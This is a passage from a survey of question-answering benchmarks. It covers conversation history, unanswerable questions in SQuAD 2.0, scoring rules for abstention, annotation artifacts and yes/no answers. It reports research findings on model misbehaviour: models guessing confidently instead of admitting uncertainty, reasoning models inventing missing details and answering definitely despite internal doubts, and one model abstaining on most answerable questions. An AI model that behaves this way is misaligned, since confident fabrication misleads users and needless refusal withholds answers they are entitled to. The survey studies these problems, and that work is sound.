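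| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 |

These losses of 6.5 to 15.3 points partly reflect a flaw in the test. The questions were written in response to human answers, so some no longer make sense when the system answers differently. For instance, a person named a band's first song, and the next question was "How did it fare?" If the system abstains on the first question, "it" refers to nothing. Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations with ExCorD and found that 23% of the questions had become invalid, 44% of them because a pronoun or other reference no longer referred to anything.

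They also had people hold 1,446 new conversations with the four systems and judge the answers. BERT's answers were correct 82.6% of the time and GraphFlow's 81.0%, although GraphFlow had the higher F1 on the standard test. On answerable questions alone, however, BERT scored 75.9% and the other three scored between 83.2% and 85.3%. BERT received the last two turns as plain text, while the other three had extra components or training for linking a question to earlier turns. When the question "Who played at the festival?" came several turns after the festival's name, BERT abstained and the others listed the bands. The questions differed between systems, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that better use of conversation history has a larger effect than the small gains on CoQA imply.

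Kim and colleagues' method, ExCorD, trains a system to give the same answer to a question and to a rewritten version that stands alone. On CoQA, it raised BERT's score only from 78.3 to 78.8, and that of RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, from 82.8 to 83.4. Replacing the original questions with rewritten ones lowered both scores, to 76.1 and 81.1. The rewriting program was trained on QuAC, and its mistakes caused errors in the answers. In one QuAC conversation, it treated "my" in the album title *My Private Nation* as a pronoun and replaced it with the band's name.

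How to handle conversation history is still an open problem. *On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* (2022) reports that methods with high benchmark scores can do badly when the setting, the subject or the amount of training data changes. *Towards Adaptive Context Management for Intelligent Conversational Question Answering* (2025) still treats choosing which earlier turns to use as a central difficulty.

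For current language models, the evidence comes mostly from ordinary chats. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models on 350 real conversations, with GPT-5 as the judge. They found that 36.4% of the users' later messages stood alone, close to the 30.5% in CoQA. Three of the four models responded about as well with only the last exchange as with the full history, but all four did clearly worse with no history. Reddy and colleagues found the same pattern in people, although many of the chats Huang and colleagues used involve code or long pieces of writing rather than short factual questions.

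Huang and colleagues also found that 14.3% of GPT-5.2's responses carried over something unwanted from an earlier reply. In one example, a user asked for code that used a different method, and the model kept a setting that belonged only to the old method. When the team replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. It might have disappeared in some of those cases anyway, because a model can give a different response each time, but probably not in all 96.

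*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026) examines conversations in which models did worse than when given the whole task at once. In 63.7% of the selected cases, changing one of the model's earlier replies improved the result. *When History Helps and Hurts* (October 2026) reports that models for images and sound are much worse at answering questions in a conversation than in isolation. Sometimes they correctly recover the relevant part of the history but fail to use it in their answer.

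## The share of unanswerable questions and the credit for abstaining

CoQA's questioners had a tip on their screen that invited questions with no answer, but they seldom followed it. Only 1.3% of CoQA's questions are unanswerable. In SQuAD 2.0 the share depends on the split:

| SQuAD 2.0 split | Questions | Unanswerable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 130,319 | 43,498 | 33.4% |
| Development | 11,873 | 5,945 | 50.1% |
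| Test | 8,862 | 4,332 | 48.9% |

Papers usually quote the share of unanswerable questions in the training set. Reddy and colleagues give 33.3% for SQuAD when they compare it with CoQA. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, give 33.4%, though they label it as the training share. Systems are scored on different data, so a reader who took 33.3% as the score for always abstaining would underestimate the test-set score by nearly 16 points.

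### What the share does to the total score

The total F1 on SQuAD 2.0 is a weighted sum:

total = *u* × *A* + (1 − *u*) × *F*

Here *u* is the share of unanswerable questions, *A* is the percentage of them on which the system abstains, and *F* is the system's average F1 on the answerable questions, counting each abstention as zero.

A system that always abstains has *A* = 100 and *F* = 0, so it scores 48.9 on the test set. The best SQuAD 1.1 system that Rajpurkar and colleagues list, a 2018 model called DocQA + ELMo, scored 85.8 on that benchmark. If it answered every question in SQuAD 2.0 and did as well as before on the answerable ones, it would have *A* = 0 and *F* = 85.8, for a total of 0.511 × 85.8, or about 43.9. That is five points lower than the score for always abstaining, which requires no reading.

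At the training set's share of unanswerable questions, the order reverses. The same reader would score about 57.2 (0.666 × 85.8), and constant abstention only 33.4. The two strategies tie when 46.2% of the questions are unanswerable, and the shares in the development and test sets are just above that. A reader that got every answerable question right but never abstained would score only 51.1 on the test set.

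When Rajpurkar and colleagues trained DocQA + ELMo on SQuAD 2.0 so that it could abstain, it scored 66.3 F1, 17.4 points above constant abstention and 23.2 below people. The total doesn't show where the system went wrong. If it kept its F1 of 85.8 on answerable questions, it must have abstained on only 46% of the unanswerable ones. If its F1 on answerable questions fell to 60 because it abstained on many of them, it must have abstained on 73% of the unanswerable ones. This difference would matter a great deal to someone choosing a system for actual use.

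In CoQA, *u* is so small that the question hardly arises. Perfect abstention is worth at most 1.3 points more than never abstaining.

### Choosing when to abstain

The systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested estimate the probability that a question is unanswerable, along with a probability for each possible answer. They abstain when the estimate for "unanswerable" exceeds a threshold. For each system, the team chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the development set, then used it on the test set. This worked slightly better than returning whichever option had the highest probability. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that this may be because the share of unanswerable questions differed between training and testing.

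A short calculation shows how large that effect could be. Let *p* be the true probability that a question is unanswerable, and let *a* be the F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the system can expect from its best span if there is an answer. Abstaining earns *p* on average and answering earns (1 − *p*) × *a*, so abstaining pays when

*p* > *a* / (1 + *a*).

With *a* = 0.858, the cut-off is 0.46. But the system learned its probabilities from data with one unanswerable question for every two answerable ones, and the development set has equal numbers of each. The odds that a question is unanswerable are therefore about twice what the system estimates. An estimate of 0.30, or odds of 3 to 7, should be corrected to odds of 6 to 7, or 0.46, so the system should start abstaining when its estimate reaches 0.30.

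This assumes that the system's probabilities are accurate for its training data and that the splits differ only in their share of unanswerable questions. Trying out thresholds on the development set requires neither assumption. The development set is suitable because its share is close to the test set's, while the training set's is not, and the test answers must not be used until the final scoring.

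A tuned abstention threshold partly reflects the benchmark's share of unanswerable questions, though. If only one in twenty of users' questions were unanswerable, the same system would abstain too often until someone retuned it.

### Two rules that don't reward constant abstention

On CoQA, a system that always replies "unknown" scores about 1.3 because very few questions call for that answer, not because of a special scoring rule.

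People agree less about CoQA's unanswerable questions than about any other answer type that Reddy and colleagues list. On the development set, human F1 is 72.3 on unanswerable questions and 89.9 on answerable ones. If one person thinks the passage implies an answer and another writes "unknown", their replies score 0 against each other. The few points available for abstaining on CoQA are therefore among its noisiest.

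System scores on these questions also need careful interpretation. DrQA, the extractive baseline, scored 55.0 on them, while Augmented DrQA scored 49.1 despite being far better overall. DrQA was trained to answer "unknown" whenever the human answer contained a word missing from the passage. This applied to about 17% of the training answers, many of them presumably "yes" or "no", so "unknown" was the target answer far more often than questions were actually unanswerable. That probably explains part of DrQA's 55.0. The 5.9-point difference between the two systems changes the overall score by less than a tenth of a point.

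Natural Questions, the set of real Google searches, has the opposite problem. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, report that annotators found no answer on the Wikipedia page for 51% of the questions, so SQuAD's rule would give constant abstention about half the points. Their metric counts only answers:

- Precision is the number of correct answers divided by the number of answers the system gave.
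- Recall is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions that have an answer.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated here over questions instead of words. A system that always abstains answers no questions correctly, so its recall is 0. Asai and Choi write that the metric is meant to prevent a model from scoring well by calling every question unanswerable.

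To see the difference, take 100 questions of which 50 have an answer, and treat every answer as simply right or wrong:

| System | SQuAD 2.0's rule | Natural Questions' F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 50 | 0 |
| Answers all 100 questions, 40 correctly | 40 | 53 |
| Answers only the 50 answerable ones, 40 correctly | 90 | 80 |

A system that answers every question scores higher than one that always abstains under the Natural Questions rule, but lower under the SQuAD 2.0 rule. Abstaining on the right questions improves the score under both rules. In the Natural Questions column, it raises precision from 40% to 80%.

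Annotators can also disagree here about whether a question has an answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues asked 25 annotators for a short answer to "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle". Fourteen chose some part of "to the lungs", six wanted a more precise phrase, and five decided that the page had no adequate short answer. Each test question in the benchmark therefore has five annotators and counts as answerable only if at least two of them found an answer.

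### The argument over "I don't know"

SQuAD 2.0 gives credit for abstaining only if the passage has no answer. When a passage clearly contains an answer, a system should return its best span even if that span has only a 20% chance of being right, because abstaining on an answerable question scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. *I-CALM*, a 2026 paper on prompting models to abstain, similarly separates questions that nobody could answer from those that have an answer the model may be unable to give.

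The current debate is mostly about the latter kind. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models state falsehoods with confidence partly because benchmarks reward guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so even a wild guess scores better. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but probably less than for a fair answer with factual errors. Developers choose between models by such scores, so in this view they end up selecting models that guess confidently when unsure.

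*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where a random pick among four options is right 25% of the time. With written answers, guessing helps only if the model has some information about the answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9.

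In their *Nature* follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks first. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it would score −56.2 and GPT-5-mini −4.8. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time and was right on 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini had ranked lower because it abstained, and apparently not because it had less factual knowledge.

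The same paper tests a simple way to reduce errors: a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered plain accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who went by accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. The pattern was the same for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Without the double check, all four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. They scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had always abstained.

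Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, doubts that more abstention means a model is following the stated rule. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. At a target of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than 1 percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher target, when they should have abstained more.

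This is strong evidence about small models but weaker evidence about the best ones, since Kalai and colleagues' four models did respond to the target. So a high abstention rate alone is weak evidence that a model decides whether to answer based on how likely it is to be right.

Moon also tried moving the decision to abstain outside the model, much as the SQuAD systems of 2018 did. The model always produced an answer and then estimated the probability that it was correct. A separate program adjusted this estimate using questions with known answers, and passed the answer on only if the adjusted estimate exceeded the target. The system answered 46% of the questions at a target of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, and at 0.5 it clearly outscored the "I abstain" prompt. But when Moon based the adjustment on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the score at 0.75 fell below that of always abstaining.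 An external threshold seems to need tuning on questions similar to those it will be used on, as SQuAD's does.

It is also unclear whether a test should announce its penalties. Kalai and colleagues favor announcing them so that a model can adapt, but they concede that real users rarely state a confidence target. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, takes 4 points off for each wrong answer without telling the systems. Under that rule, answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. The scores therefore reflect how cautious a product is as sold. If the rule were stated, they would also reflect how well the product follows instructions.

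Developers can instead give credit for abstaining during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Moon had less success teaching a 7-billion-parameter model to follow stated targets. After training at targets of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. After training at four targets, it answered fewer questions as the target rose, as intended. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words." before each question raised the share it answered at a target of 0.75 from 5% to 93%.

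## Why SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions have no answer, and how models detect them

Some questions have no answer because the passage doesn't mention what they ask about, others because they assume something the passage contradicts, and a few because they make no sense. A model may be good at spotting one kind and bad at another. Two datasets with the same share of unanswerable questions can therefore test different abilities.

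### Two hand classifications

Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 random unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0's development set and sorted them by how each one departs from its passage:

| Type | Share | What the passage says | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | 21% | It quotes a sea level projection from a Third Assessment Report | "What was the projection of sea level increases in the fourth assessment report?" |
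| Antonym | 20% | The extinction of the dinosaurs let the rainforest spread | "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?" |
| Mutual exclusion | 15% | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers | "What service did BSkyB give away for free unconditionally?" |
| Negation | 9% | Hospital pharmacies outsource risky preparations | "What types of pharmacy functions have never been outsourced?" |
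| Impossible condition | 4% | Union forces left Jacksonville and later retreated to it | "After what battle did Union forces leave Jacksonville for good?" |
| Other | 24% | A 2011 study blamed the Black Death on the bacterium *Y. pestis* | "Who discovered Y. pestis?" |
| In fact answerable | 7% | | |

Entity swaps, antonyms and negations make up half of the sample. A worker can write any of these by changing a word or two in an answerable question, as the tutorial suggested.

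Yatskar classified 230 of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions and 73 of QuAC's by what is wrong with the question:

| Type | Example | SQuAD 2.0 | QuAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense reference ("entity salad") | Why a problem is "NQ-complete", a made-up term | 21.3% | 5.5% |
| False premise | "When is the correlation positive?", when the passage calls it strictly negative | 21.3% | 0% |
| Topic error | Earthquakes in California, when the article is about Southern California | 13.5% | 16.4% |
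| Missing information | January's record high, in an article about temperature extremes | 16.1% | 71.2% |
| Negated content | Who did not cause the Holy Roman Empire's dissolution | 16.1% | 0% |
| In fact answerable | | 10.9% | 6.8% |

Most of QuAC's unanswerable questions have no answer because the text lacks the information, but this is true of less than a sixth of SQuAD 2.0's. QuAC's questioners could not see the text, so they asked reasonable questions that it happened not to cover. Yatskar notes that people would be unlikely to ask some of SQuAD 2.0's questions without knowing the passage well.

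In Yatskar's samples, 50.1% of SQuAD 2.0's questions are unanswerable, compared with 20.2% of QuAC's. Multiplying these figures by the share of each dataset's unanswerable questions that ask for missing information gives 8.1% of all questions in SQuAD 2.0 and 14.4% in QuAC. QuAC therefore has proportionally more questions that test whether a system can detect that a document omits something, even though a smaller share of its questions is unanswerable.

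CoQA is of little use here. Yatskar found only five unanswerable questions in 50 of its passages, and two of those had an answer.

The two classifications of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions use different categories but have similar results. Rajpurkar and colleagues' "other" group, in which the passage doesn't imply an answer, makes up 24% of their sample. Yatskar's closest equivalents, missing information and topic errors, add up to 29.6%. Most of the remaining questions conflict with the passage or make no sense.

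### Planted wrong answers

The plausible wrong answers that workers highlighted mislead both systems and people. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that when either answered an unanswerable question, about half of the answers exactly matched the highlighted one.

The team also checked whether a program could have written equally hard questions. They added two kinds of automatic unanswerable questions to SQuAD 1.1, about as many as there were answerable ones, and trained and tested the same systems on each version. One method paired a question with another paragraph from the same article that shared many of its words. The other edited questions by rule, replacing names and numbers with similar ones, and nouns and adjectives with antonyms. DocQA + ELMo got these F1 scores:

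| Source of the unanswerable questions | F1 |
|---|---|
| Rule-based edits | 89.6 |
| Another paragraph of the article | 83.0 |
| Workers (SQuAD 2.0, development set) | 67.6 |

The answerable questions are the same in all three tests. If the system handled them equally well each time, the 22-point gap between the first and last rows would mean that it recognized rule-based questions as unanswerable 44 percentage points more often than the workers' questions. The true difference is probably smaller, because a system that can't tell answerable from unanswerable questions also abstains on answerable ones.

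This result is a little surprising, since entity swaps and antonyms are also the workers' two most common named tricks. But Rajpurkar and colleagues point out that the rules produce much less varied questions. A system trained on thousands of examples can learn the patterns in that program's edits.

### Negation as a giveaway

Workers writing unanswerable questions had a habit of adding "n't" or "never". Sen and Saffari found that 85% of the training questions with "n't" and 89% of those with "never" are unanswerable, compared with a third of all training questions. This is an annotation artifact, a regularity in how people wrote the questions that lets a system guess without reading the passage.

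For 85% of questions containing "n't" to be unanswerable, given the overall share of unanswerable questions, "n't" must be about 11 times as common in unanswerable questions as in answerable ones. For "never", the ratio is about 16. On the evenly split development set, a system that abstained whenever it saw "n't" would be right on about 92% of the questions containing it.

Sen and Saffari negated every test question to see how their five BERT models, each trained on one dataset, handle negation. For example, they changed "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and a model that still answered "Rollo" had not accounted for the negation. They scored the answers to the negated questions against the original answers, so a lower score is better.

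| Dataset | F1 on original questions with answers | F1 after negation | Unanswerable among "n't" questions | Unanswerable among "never" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 78.5 | 2.0 | 85% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 46.8 | 42.0 | 31% | 48% |
| Natural Questions | 70.6 | 68.9 | 37% | 34% |
| QuAC | 20.3 | 16.1 | 17% | 17% |
| NewsQA | 56.3 | 52.3 | 14% | 6% |

Sen and Saffari compare each model's F1 on negated questions with its F1 on all questions, which is 75.6 for the SQuAD 2.0 model. But that model's F1 of 2.0 on negated questions almost certainly covers only questions that originally had an answer, because otherwise a model that abstained on every negated question would score about 50. The first column therefore uses the scores on answerable questions from another of their experiments. By this comparison, the other four models ignored negation even more than Sen and Saffari report,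 keeping 79% to 98% of their F1 rather than 48% to 94%.

The SQuAD model abstains when asked who wasn't the Norse leader, as a careful reader would. It appears to be the only model that understands "not", but this test can't distinguish understanding from having learned to abstain whenever a question contains "n't" or "never".

Negated questions that have an answer could separate models that handle negation correctly from models that treat it as a sign that a question is unanswerable. If a passage says that a fire destroyed every church in a town except St. Mary's, "Which church wasn't destroyed?" is answerable, but a model that relies on the cue would abstain. About 15% of SQuAD 2.0's training questions with "n't" have an answer, so similar questions in the development set could serve as a small test.

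The evidence favors the explanation that the model uses negation as a cue that a question is unanswerable. Sen and Saffari cite an earlier experiment in which Kassner and Schütze negated 305 SQuAD 1.1 questions by hand and found that BERT largely ignored the negation. The model reacted to negation after training on SQuAD 2.0, where the cue is strong, but not after training on the four datasets where it is weak or absent. Inserting an extra word doesn't by itself cause the change, since adding "really", "definitely" or "actually" to every question lowered the SQuAD model's F1 only from 75.6 to 69.5. These results don't rule out that the model also learned something about meaning.

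Negative words can't be worth many points as a cue. Negation appears in 9% of the unanswerable questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted, and 16.1% of the questions in Yatskar's sample ask for negated content. Even if all of these contain an obvious negative word, a system that abstained on every question with such a word would gain only about 4 to 7 points on the development set, after allowing for the few answerable questions it would skip.

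Word overlap is a more general clue. Sen and Saffari found that fewer of their five models recognized an unanswerable question when more of its words occurred in the passage. The models seem to use shared words as a sign that the answer is nearby, which is misleading when a worker wrote the question by changing one word of an answerable one.

### Guessing from the question alone

A more direct test for artifacts is to train a classifier to predict whether a question has an answer without giving it the passage. Asai and Choi did this with BERT for SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and TyDi QA, a set of questions by native speakers of 11 languages. They compared it with strong question-answering systems that were also given the text, counting any answer from those systems as a prediction that the question was answerable. Scores are the percentage of questions classified correctly.

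| Dataset | Always guessing the more common class | Question only | Question and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0 | 63.0 | 94.1 |
| Natural Questions | 58.9 | 72.7 | 82.5 |
| TyDi QA | 58.2 | 70.2 | 79.4 |

Asai and Choi were somewhat surprised that the classifier reached only 63.0% on SQuAD 2.0. They suggest that the workers succeeded in making unanswerable questions look answerable, which left few clues in the wording. On this evidence, it is easier to tell from the wording alone whether a real Google search has an answer than whether a question written by these paid workers does.

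The classifier scored higher on Natural Questions (72.7) than on SQuAD 2.0 (63.0) mostly because guessing already works better on Natural Questions. It beat guessing by 13.8 points on Natural Questions and 13.0 on SQuAD 2.0. Negation alone could account for 4 to 7 of the 13 points on SQuAD 2.0.

The larger difference between SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions is how much the passage helps. The question alone provides 29% of the full system's gain over guessing on SQuAD 2.0 and 58% on Natural Questions, and the passage provides the rest. A high score for detecting unanswerable questions is therefore better evidence that a model has used the passage on SQuAD 2.0 than on Natural Questions, despite the negation artifact.

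Asai and Choi attribute the pattern to the kinds of questions people type into a search engine. They examined 50 Natural Questions items that both the classifier and the full system got right, and judged 32% of them obviously vague or invalid. Others contained phrases such as "which of the following", which makes no sense without a list, or asked for lists such as the top ten air defense systems in the world, which a single paragraph is unlikely to cover.

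They also sorted 450 unanswerable items from Natural Questions by cause and measured how often each system wrongly predicted that there was an answer. The error rates come from a slightly smaller set of items.

| Cause | Share | Errors, question only | Errors, with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-defined question | 38% | 8.5% | 7.2% |
| Factual question paired with the wrong page | 25% | 33.9% | 24.1% |
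| Needs a long explanation | 20% | 16.9% | 22.9% |
| Annotator missed the answer | 8% | 47.2% | 48.6% |
| Needs several paragraphs or pages | 6% | 27.5% | 18.5% |
| False premise | 3% | 42.8% | 14.3% |

Only 3% of these searches have false premises, compared with Yatskar's figure of 21.3% for SQuAD 2.0. One example is a search for the Harry Potter film released in 2008, a year when none came out. The text helps a great deal with false premises, although there were only 14 such searches to test. It helps much less with factual questions about the wrong page. When asked who sang "angel of my life", the system confidently returned Billy Joel because the page was about his song "My Life".

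"Unanswerable" has a weaker meaning in Natural Questions, where it often means only that the dataset paired a question with a page that doesn't answer it. Asai and Choi found answers to most of the factual questions elsewhere, with three-quarters of those answers on websites other than Wikipedia.

Systems that see the text score 82.5 on Natural Questions, where any two annotators agree only 78.9% of the time on whether a question has an answer. The systems are therefore more consistent with the labels than annotators are with each other. They also have to search a page that averages 131 paragraphs, while SQuAD provides one. The lower score on Natural Questions reflects disagreement about the labels and a longer search, as well as harder questions.

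A question written to be unanswerable usually has a definite flaw that a reader can find by comparing it with one paragraph. Naturally occurring questions often don't divide sharply into answerable and unanswerable, because a page can answer them partly, so a model's success on the first kind is weak evidence that it will succeed on the second.

### Wrong and debatable labels

Both hand classifications found that the passage answers some of the questions SQuAD 2.0 labels unanswerable, 7% of them in one and 10.9% in the other. These figures are compatible, given the small samples. If the test set is similar, a correct answer is marked wrong on between 3.4% and 5.3% of all its questions. A perfect reader would then score at most about 95 to 97, and the leaderboard's record of 93.2 F1 is close to that. A trained system could in principle exceed this maximum by learning which answerable questions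 the workers tended to mislabel.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked 250 SQuAD 2.0 questions as part of a review of fifteen benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every item on which at least one model disagreed with the label. The team's dataset card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists the results for SQuAD 2.0:

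| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| All models agreed with the label, so nobody inspected it | 78 |
| Inspected and confirmed | 43 |
| Kept with a revised list of answers | 43 |
| Rejected | 86 |

Vendrow and colleagues rejected 34% of the SQuAD 2.0 questions they checked, more than in the two other reading-comprehension sets, HotpotQA (67 of 250, or 27%) and DROP (41 of 250, or 16%). They counted only four of the SQuAD 2.0 questions as mislabelled. Many of the rejected questions were too open-ended for anyone to list every acceptable answer, such as "What did the Edict do for Huguenots in France?"

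Others were unanswerable questions that make no sense. The team's example is "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which they traced to a worker who had replaced "is" with "isn't" in an existing SQuAD question. The label is correct because the passage can't answer the question. But abstaining here doesn't show that a model can notice missing information, and a model can use the "n't" to predict that the question is unanswerable.

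Before the cleaning, 24 models made an average of 56.2 errors on the 250 questions, or 22%. On the 164 that remained afterward, they averaged 9.9, or 6%. The strict cleaning makes the models look better partly because it removes hard cases along with bad ones. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest errors, three each, and o3-mini made 35.

One of the remaining errors involves a fair unanswerable question. According to the passage, contractors must have utility lines marked before they dig a foundation, which makes damage to the lines less likely. The question is "What does digging a foundation prevent damage to?" Digging doesn't prevent damage, so the right response is to abstain, but 20 of the 24 models answered with the utility lines. They probably matched the question to the nearest sensible one. A person might do the same out of politeness. A helpful reply would correct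 the question and then answer it, but SQuAD's scoring has no way to reward that.

### SQuAD 2.0 inside AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, to test whether language models abstain when they should. They left out Natural Questions because models could answer many of its supposedly unanswerable questions without the text. A small language model judges whether each response is an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. These are averages across the datasets:

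| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstains when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen2.5 32B with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

Training models to reason before answering raised accuracy slightly but lowered correct abstention by an average of 24 percentage points in the two pairs. The reasoning models often filled in the missing details with made-up ones. Sometimes their reasoning included doubts, but their final answer was definite. Model size made little difference, as Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. A prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

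Kirichenko and colleagues group the datasets into six scenarios and put SQuAD 2.0 under "underspecified context", meaning that a question could be answered if the passage contained more information. By Yatskar's count, this category fits the 16.1% with missing information and perhaps the 13.5% with topic errors. No extra text would answer a question about a made-up term, and questions with false premises belong in a separate scenario. A model's SQuAD 2.0 result is therefore a weaker measure of how it handles missing context than the grouping implies.

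*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which reuses AbstentionBench, keeps the same grouping. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) separates its datasets more finely. It describes SQuAD 2.0's questions as plausible but unsupported by the passage, and contrasts them with MuSiQue's, where the dataset's makers removed one of the documents needed to answer them.

### Results for models of 2026

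*SAGE-QA* tested current models on 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions. The leading commercial models wrongly answered between 8.50% and 11.26% of the unanswerable ones. Open-weight models without extra training answered between 28.88% and 51.06%.

Gemini answered 138 more of the unanswerable questions than Claude. If these two models are the ends of the commercial range, then 5,000 of the 10,000 questions are unanswerable, and Claude answered 425 of them and Gemini 563. Yatskar and Rajpurkar et al. found that 7% to 10.9% of such questions do have an answer, which would be 350 to 545 of the 5,000. Some of the responses counted as errors are therefore probably correct. Nobody can tell whether these models are close to perfect on SQuAD 2.0 or still make several hundred real mistakes without checking those responses by hand.

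Gemini still had the higher exact-match score because it matched the reference on 283 more answerable questions than Claude. Its net lead was 145 questions, or 1.45 points. With a different mix of questions, Claude would be ahead if more than about two-thirds were unanswerable. Most of Claude's deficit came from answers that didn't match the reference wording, so the deficit is weak evidence of which model reads better.

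Training on SQuAD 2.0 raised the exact-match scores of three open-weight models by 21 to 34 points, and the models answered fewer unanswerable questions and abstained on fewer answerable ones. After training, Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters gave almost the same number of correct answers, but the larger one correctly abstained on 327 more questions. Some of these gains may come from learned artifacts, since the training questions contain the same "n't" and "never" pattern.

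Other methods leave more room for improvement. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) trains a model on its own responses with guidance from a weaker model and a stronger one. On the full SQuAD 2.0 development set, the trained Qwen3 model abstained on 71.59% of the unanswerable questions and the Llama model on 73.04%. Unanswerable questions made up 26.51% of Qwen3's training set and 49.91% of Llama's, so the larger share didn't obviously lead to much more abstention, though the models differ in other ways.

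Good results on SQuAD 2.0 don't guarantee good results when an answer is absent. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) gives models several questions with a shared pool of possible answers and removes some of the correct ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model in this test, still answered 21% of the questions left without a correct option on RACE (English exam questions) and 17% on QuALITY (long texts). The Qwen models answered 90% to 100% of such questions. The format differs from SQuAD's, and a pool of options may make a model more likely to pick one.

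A high abstention rate can also come from general caution. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with no passage to read. When the correct answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised the rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, a statistically significant increase for just two models. Astra had the largest increase, to 74.1%. That would look like a good score on a test made up only of unanswerable questions, even though Astra also abstained on most questions that had a correct option.

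## Yes/no answers: a fifth of CoQA, almost none of SQuAD

In CoQA, 11.1% of the answers are "yes" and 8.7% are "no", a total of 19.8%. Reddy and colleagues report 0.0% and 0.1% for SQuAD. SQuAD's answers have to be spans, and a passage can imply the answer to a yes/no question without containing either word. For example, one CoQA question asks whether a sport is played outside, and the passage describes it as indoor football. The answer is "no", but the closest span in the passage is "indoor", which would score 0. SQuAD's workers therefore had little reason to write such questions. The 0.1% of answers that are "no" presumably come from passages that contain the word.

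In CoQA, 20.7% of questions open with a yes/no word such as "did" or "is", which is close to the share of answers that are yes or no. The two groups overlap heavily but aren't identical. For example, "Is Jenny older or younger?" opens like a yes/no question, but its answer is "older".

### What a constant "yes" earns

A system that answers "yes" to every CoQA question scores about 11. It gets 56% of the yes/no questions right (11.1 divided by 19.8). A system that recognizes yes/no questions by their first word and answers "yes" to all of them can therefore add about 11 points to its score from the other questions. Answering "no" to all of them would add 8.7 points, and answering all of them correctly would add 19.8, so at most 8.7 points of a CoQA score depend on telling "yes" from "no".

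Reddy and colleagues scored their systems by answer type on the development set. The fourth column is the unweighted average of the two before it, so a system that always gave the same yes/no answer would score 50 there, however common each answer is.

| System | Answer is "yes" | Answer is "no" | Average of the two | Answer is a span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence | 69.6 | 60.2 | 64.9 | 20.2 |
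| Sequence-to-sequence with copying | 69.9 | 60.3 | 65.1 | 43.6 |
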